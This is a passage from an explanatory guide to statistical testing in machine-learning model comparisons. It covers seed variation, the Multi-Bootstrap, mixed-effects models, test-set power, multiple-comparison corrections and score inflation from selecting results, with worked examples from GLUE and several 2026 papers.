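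That result depends on assuming normality, which a randomisation test that swaps whole runs doesn't require. But with three runs per recipe, the six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-tailed p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. With five runs per recipe there are 252 ways, and the minimum is 0.008. Matching runs by seed number and counting how many pairs each recipe wins is a poor alternative, because five pairs, like the five folds discussed earlier, cannot give a two-tailed p-value below 0.05.

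*EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis et al., 2026) trained BERT and a version pretrained on legal text to find reporting duties in EU laws, using five seeds for each model. The legal version's F1 was 1.8 points higher (Welch's test, p = 0.31). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +5.6 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one. Five seeds were easily enough to show that full fine-tuning beat LoRA on ordinary BERT, where the difference was 9.2 points (p < 0.001).

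They trained the larger language models only once each and used a bootstrap over test items instead. They considered this fair because the bootstrap standard deviations (about 2 points) were similar to those between BERT's seeds. But the bootstrap doesn't measure variation between training runs, and a comparison of recipes has to allow for both kinds of variation. If the larger models vary between seeds as much as BERT does, two single runs would differ by about 3 points through training alone. Llama's F1 is only 2.5 points above Mistral's, so its lead, though statistically significant, is weak evidence that its recipe is better.

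Showing that two recipes are equally good takes even more runs. Knopov and Shvai describe an earlier experiment with two runs per method, in which scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They wanted to show that the true difference was below 0.01. Two runs per method gave them only about a 3% chance of doing so. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

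### A test for every pair of runs

Another approach is to repeat the item-level tests on pairs of runs. In *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations for Text Classification*, Büyüköz (2020) trained two kinds of classifier five times each, ran randomisation and McNemar tests on all 25 pairs, and combined the p-values by taking their harmonic mean (25 divided by the sum of 1/*p*).

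The smallest p-values dominate a harmonic mean. If 24 pairs have a p-value of 0.5 and one has 0.0001, their harmonic mean is 0.0025. A single p-value of zero makes the mean zero, so Büyüköz also reports the mean of the non-zero values. Adding 1 to the count and to the number of trials, as described earlier, would have avoided the zeros.

The more serious problem is that a small combined p-value is only evidence against the null hypothesis that no pair of checkpoints differs, and that hypothesis is also false for ten runs of one recipe. In the example with a standard deviation of 1 point and 1,000 items, dividing ten such runs into two groups of five would give a harmonic mean below 0.05 more often than not. More seeds make this worse because they increase the chance of an extreme pair. Büyüköz's harmonic mean of 3 × 10⁻²³ for McNemar's test on customer reviews is therefore much weaker evidence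 about the two methods than it appears. The 25 tests are still useful for describing the results, for example by reporting the number of pairs in which each recipe wins.

### Resampling seeds and items

A t-test on several runs compares two recipes only on the test set those runs share, and one recipe may happen to suit the sampled items. Knopov and Shvai point out that more runs do not reduce this error and that the spread between runs does not reveal it. Suppose the two recipes' chances of classifying an item correctly typically differ by 20 percentage points, in either direction. With 1,000 items, this variation alone gives the difference in accuracy a standard error of 0.6 points, however many runs are trained.

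The Multi-Bootstrap by Sellam and colleagues covers both sources of variation:

1. Draw runs with replacement from those of each recipe.
2. Draw test items with replacement, using the same items for every run.
3. Calculate the metric for each drawn run, average within each recipe and subtract.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

If the runs of both recipes start from the same set of pretrained models, step 1 should draw matching pairs, which removes the variation that both recipes inherit from those models. The method works for macro F1 as well as accuracy because it recalculates the metric each time.

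Accounting for variation between seeds can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a paper on learning from long sensor recordings, uses five seeds per method. In one comparison, averaging over the seeds and then resampling only households gave a difference of 0.0037, with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling seeds as well gave a wider interval, from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

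*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found a similar contrast using three seeds and chrF++, which scores generated text by its overlap with a reference. Resampling items showed that one small model was worse than two others and that a larger model was slightly better than its smaller version. Intervals based on seeds confirmed none of these differences.

With few runs, the bootstrap understates the variation between them. Three runs drawn with replacement vary less than three new runs would, and the bootstrap does not account for how poorly three runs estimate the spread. If seeds cause most of the variation, the bootstrap's 95% interval is a little over half as wide as a t-test's with three runs per recipe, and about three-quarters as wide with five. A bootstrap interval from three seeds that barely excludes zero is therefore weak evidence of a difference between recipes.

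### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes each item's score as a sum of separate effects:

score = overall mean + recipe + run + item + (recipe × item) + error.

The recipe is a fixed effect because the researcher wants to compare these particular recipes. The run and the item are random effects, meaning draws from wider populations to which the conclusion should apply. The recipe × item term allows a recipe to be better on some items than on others. Williams recommends distinguishing fixed from random effects when planning a comparison, and describes an analysis of variance with separate factors for the algorithm, the training set and the test item. Unlike the t-test, this model separates the uncertainty due to runs from the uncertainty due to items, so the researcher can decide whether to train more runs or label more items.

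The standard mixed-effects model assumes that effects are additive and that the random effects are normally distributed. Right-or-wrong scores are not normally distributed, so a logistic version, which models the probability of a correct label, suits accuracy better. Macro F1 has no per-item scores, so the model does not apply to it directly.

Three or five runs are too few to estimate the variance between runs reliably, and the software may well estimate it as zero. If it does, the model treats the predictions as if they all came from one fixed classifier, which is the same mistake as pooling several seeds in McNemar's test. A researcher with so few runs should check the result against a t-test on the runs' scores.

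All four methods also leave out variation from the choice of training data if every run uses the same labelled examples. Williams treats the training set as the main random factor in comparisons of learning algorithms, and recommends using several independent training sets when there is enough data. With one training set and many seeds, the conclusion applies to recipes trained on those examples, and the other recipe could perform better when both are trained on newly collected examples.

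## Small test sets, many comparisons and late choices

Training more checkpoints does not help if the test set is too small to show the difference between them, if researchers run many tests, or if they decide what to report after seeing the scores.

### The GLUE survey of 2020

Card and colleagues studied the problem of small test sets on GLUE, which was then a standard benchmark. They read 14 papers whose models scored at least as well as BERT and found 57 claims of improvement on tasks scored by accuracy. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set.

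For each task, they took the model with the best accuracy on the leaderboard in May 2020 and used their equation for agreement, given earlier, to predict the number of discordant items between that model and a slightly better one. From this they calculated the minimum detectable difference at 80% power. The last column shows the average improvement papers had claimed.

| Task | Test items | Best accuracy | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
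|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On the three smallest test sets, typical gains were well below what the test could reliably detect. The best model on WNLI made about eight errors, so a new model would have had to correct nearly all of them for the test to reliably detect its gain. The average claimed gain on WNLI was only two or three items. The average for each of the three tasks comes from only four to eight claims. Most of these claims were comparisons with weaker baselines than those of May 2020, so Card and colleagues expected later gains to be even smaller.

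Card and colleagues also estimated whether each of the 57 claims would have been significant if tested, using the other papers to predict each claim's power. By these estimates, 26 claims had adequate power and 29 would have been significant (21 of the 26 with adequate power and 8 of the 31 without). The estimates are rough because they had to predict the number of discordant items instead of counting them.

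Significance tests were becoming rarer in machine translation at about the same time. *Tacet* (2026), which presents a programming language that tracks statistical tests, cites a survey by Marie and colleagues of 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020. The yearly share of papers that tested significance never exceeded 65% and fell sharply after 2016.

### Why significant results from weak tests are too large

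The eight significant claims without adequate power probably overstate the true gains the most, because a low-powered test gives a significant result only when chance adds a lot to the true difference. The table shows the average size of significant gaps, calculated with a normal approximation.

| Power | Average significant gap ÷ true difference |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
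| 80% | 1.1 |

If a new model really were 0.63 points better on MRPC, the average claimed gain, a test on 1,725 items would detect the difference about a fifth of the time. The gaps that reached significance would average about 1.4 points, more than twice the true gain.

### A fine-tuning study with 150 to 198 items per test

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked whether fine-tuning on Arabic cultural questions helps models understand idioms and proverbs, and whether fine-tuning on proverbs and poetry helps them answer cultural questions. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 150 idioms, 198 proverbs and 180 cultural questions, all multiple choice. They ran each test three times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

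Their tables list 96 comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base model. In 72 of these, fewer than 20 items were discordant. In eight, fewer than six were discordant, which is too few for an exact test to reach significance.

Five of the 96 comparisons were significant at 0.05. Attia and colleagues, who count 72 tests, say this is close to what chance would produce, and they treat the individual results as descriptive. They slightly understate the evidence, because the exact test gives far fewer than 5% false positives with so few discordant items. For the numbers in their tables, chance would produce about 2.3 significant results. Five is still weak evidence, since the three runs of each test use the same items.

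They base their main claims on pooled results for all four models. One of the eight pooled effects was significant. Fine-tuning on poetry raised accuracy on idioms by 2.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.3, p = 0.021). They attribute this gain to the figurative content of the poetry, because fine-tuning on general Arabic language and grammar questions lowered accuracy on idioms. However, most of the scores they report for this control are impossible on a test of 150 items, and all twelve fit a test of 325. The control models were therefore probably tested on a different version, and their scores cannot be paired with the others.

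### How many predictions would reverse the verdict

A reader can check how fragile a significant result is by counting the predictions that would have to change to make it non-significant. The reader starts with the discordant items, which only one model got right, and supposes that the winning model had also misclassified one of the items both models got right. This adds one to the number of items that only the other model got right. The reader then recalculates the p-value and repeats the change until the p-value exceeds 0.05.

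For example, Llama fine-tuned on poetry was right on 22 idioms that the base model got wrong, and wrong on 7 that the base model got right. A split of 22 to 8 gives a p-value of 0.016, 22 to 9 gives 0.029 and 22 to 10 gives 0.0501, so three changed predictions are enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. Removing wins instead would take five changes (17 to 7, p = 0.064). The table reports the smaller count for each of the five significant comparisons.

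| Model and training data | Test | Only fine-tuned right, only base right | p-value | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, poetry | Idioms | 22, 7 | 0.008 | 3 |
| ALLaM, cultural data | Proverbs | 3, 14 | 0.013 | 2 |
| Qwen, cultural data | Idioms | 7, 0 | 0.016 | 1 |
| ALLaM, poetry | Cultural questions | 2, 11 | 0.022 | 1 |
| Fanar, cultural data | Proverbs | 1, 8 | 0.039 | 1 |

These counts are small compared with the effect of reordering the answer options. The Fanar base model got 116, 109 and 120 of the 150 idioms right in the three runs. Llama's net gain from poetry was 12, 15 and 4 idioms.

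*The Neutrality Boundary Framework* (2025) cites a medical precedent for counting how many predictions would have to change for a difference to lose significance, the "fragility index" that Walsh and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2014. The count adds no evidence beyond the p-value, and it grows with the test set. For example, the split of 787 to 684 between two leaderboard models in an earlier section has the same p-value as Llama's 22 to 7, but about 27 predictions would have to change. The count is mainly useful for comparison with known sources of error, such as wrong labels. If a test set contains five doubtful labels, a result that depends on one prediction is not convincing.

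### Corrections for many comparisons

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on a shared test set are usually correlated, which tends to lower this figure. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests was significant 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

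The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, *m*. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both keep the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm's method never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni has little advantage beyond its simplicity.

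The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest of the *m* p-values is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and treats the results with the *k* smallest p-values as significant. The proof covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but pairwise comparisons of the same models may not meet these conditions.

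Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models, which make 15 pairs, on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro. The table lists the six smallest p-values and the level each has to meet.

| Gap (points) | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | < 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
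| 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| 2.5 | 0.051 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |

Without correction, five pairs of models differ significantly. Three remain significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction, while all five would under the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Mandujano Reyes describes the other two differences as indistinguishable from noise. This goes too far, because failing a strict test does not show that two models are equal, and both gaps are nearly as large as that of the third pair that remains significant.

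The third pair, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, has a p-value of 0.0034 in a mixed-effects model, just above the Bonferroni threshold. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign of how much a close ranking can depend on the procedure. But Holm's method would count the difference as significant in the mixed-effects model too, since its threshold at that rank is 0.0038.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. Dividing the 0.05 level by 15 raises the number of items needed for 80% power by about 80%. For a 2-point difference with 10% discordant items, the number rises from 1,950 to about 3,500. The loss of power is larger with hundreds of comparisons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for survey respondents, makes 666 pairwise comparisons with 100 respondents. The correction raises its minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations,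 and offsetting this would take nearly three times as many respondents.

The claim determines which tests to count. As with metrics, a main comparison that the researcher names in advance needs no correction for secondary ones. If any of several comparisons could become the main result, all of them count, including those that the paper doesn't report. Chandrahas's library applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every pairwise comparison for this reason. Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, suits a search through many candidates when the researcher will retest the promising ones, while Holm suits a final claim. For the poetry result, multiplying the p-value of 0.021 by eight, the number of pooled tests, gives 0.17, and the result would not be significant under any of the three methods.

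Many papers still don't correct for multiple comparisons. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies of SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of rare classes. Of these studies, 27 apply a corrected procedure, 19 run only uncorrected pairwise tests, and 19 report no test. The studies with only uncorrected tests compare the new method with a median of six competitors.

### Choosing after seeing the scores

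Correcting for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many there were, but that number may be unknown if the researcher tried several checkpoints, seeds or prompts on the test set and kept the best.

Suppose a team trains ten checkpoints that are all as accurate in the population as a rival model, and for any two of the eleven models, exactly one is correct on 10% of items. On 1,000 test items, the best of the ten will score about 1.1 points above their average by luck. If the team tests only that checkpoint against the rival, it will find a significant lead about 14% of the time instead of 2.5%. Choosing the checkpoint on separate development data brings the rate back to 2.5%.

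Ranking models by score on a leaderboard involves the same kind of selection. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much this selection inflates the winner's score. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, rank the models on each draw, and measure how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale down the average excess to estimate the inflation for the full number of tasks.

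On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of these rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Correcting for the inflation reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

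Studies differ on how much researchers inflate scores by selecting among results. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran experiments on 2,047 tabular data sets with a median of about 1,900 rows, measuring AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Reporting the best seed inflated AUC by 0.045 on average, and choosing among model configurations by their test scores inflated it by 0.040. The seed effect disappeared by 5,000 rows. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found much less inflation on 58 data sets, where software searched automatically for the best classifier. Choosing by test score instead of validation score gained only 0.11 points of accuracy with 2 candidates and 0.27 with 80. When candidates make mostly the same errors, chance differences between their scores are small, so the inflation depends on more than the number of attempts.

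When a study chooses its settings on the data it later tests on, a significance test on the same data cannot correct for that selection, as *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* notes. Using fresh test data avoids the problem. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists a stricter significance level as one proposed safeguard when evaluation choices are flexible. This helps, but setting the right level requires knowing how many choices the researcher tried.

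### A macro F1 lead that depended on thresholds

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) present a classifier that labels Polish texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. It gives each category a probability and assigns the label if the probability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. They compare it with Sójka, an existing classifier of similar size, on a benchmark of 520 prompts, using about a third to tune the thresholds and the rest for testing.

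| Thresholds | Baszta, macro F1 | Sójka, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.619 |
| Only Baszta tuned | 0.699 | 0.619 |
| Both tuned | 0.712 | 0.782 |

The rows use slightly different parts of the benchmark. Baszta leads only when it alone has tuned thresholds. The middle row is relevant to someone who would use Sójka exactly as published, but it doesn't show that Baszta is the better model.

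The last row doesn't show that Sójka is better either, since the 95% interval for Baszta's difference runs from −26 to +5 points. Macro F1 is so uncertain here because some categories are tiny. Only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar, yet that category alone gave Sójka a 6.4-point advantage in macro F1 in an earlier comparison on the whole benchmark.

Baszta still leads in micro F1, which pools all label decisions. Tuning Sójka cuts this lead from 34.5 points to 2.6, and the remaining lead has a one-tailed p-value of 0.011. Górski and colleagues tested five configurations against Sójka on this benchmark, and multiplying the p-value by five to correct for this gives 0.055. A two-tailed test would roughly double that. The size of the lead also means little, because 505 of the 520 prompts involve crime. A program that labels every prompt "crime" and nothing else gets a micro F1 of 0.910, above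 Sójka's 0.903 and just below Baszta's 0.929.

The benchmark contains no safe texts, and the tuned thresholds that gave Baszta its macro F1 of 0.699 label every safe text as crime. With thresholds fitted on data that include safe texts, Baszta flags 5.5% of them, but its macro F1 on the benchmark falls to 0.496.

Górski and colleagues also chose their final model by its results on this benchmark, and neither equal tuning nor a correction for five tests can fix that. They report all of these problems themselves. They also ran both systems on four other public test sets that had not been used to choose either system, and each system scored higher on two of them.

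### Fragile results as exploratory evidence

Some researchers argue that a fragile result can still be useful if they label it exploratory. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports 18 significance tests without correction, and argues that stating which results are descriptive is more honest than correcting mechanically. It also discloses repeating two tests on more data because the first p-values, 0.061 and 0.122, were inconclusive.

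There is a good case for this, because strict correction on a small test set would hide most real improvements, and a team choosing which of ten ideas to pursue can tolerate a few false leads. But a label helps only if it appears wherever the result is reported and readers also learn how many tests and choices preceded the result. Attia and colleagues are careful in their appendix, but their abstract reports the poetry gain as "p < 0.05" without mentioning the other seven pooled tests, and presents it as evidence of transfer between types of figurative language.

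Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that the wording of a claim should match its evidence. Oh checked comparisons between top models on ten leaderboards that average over several tasks. A comparison counted as fragile if the gap was small relative to its variation across tasks, if the leader won on 60% of tasks or fewer, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the ranking. More than half of the comparisons were fragile, partly because meeting one criterion was enough. Oh argues that fragile results can still support the claim that a model ranks first on average, but not that it is generally superior.

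An exploratory result is much more convincing if the researcher holds back some data to check it. Roth calls the leakage study exploratory, but assigned each data set to a discovery half or a confirmation half before running the experiments. All testable effects found in the discovery half appeared again in the confirmation half.

Testing the same models once on a new set of idioms would check the poetry result. The width of the reported interval suggests that about 210 idioms would give 80% power if the true gain is 2.3 points. Since significant gains on small test sets tend to be too large, it would be safer to plan for a gain half that size, which would take about 850 idioms.
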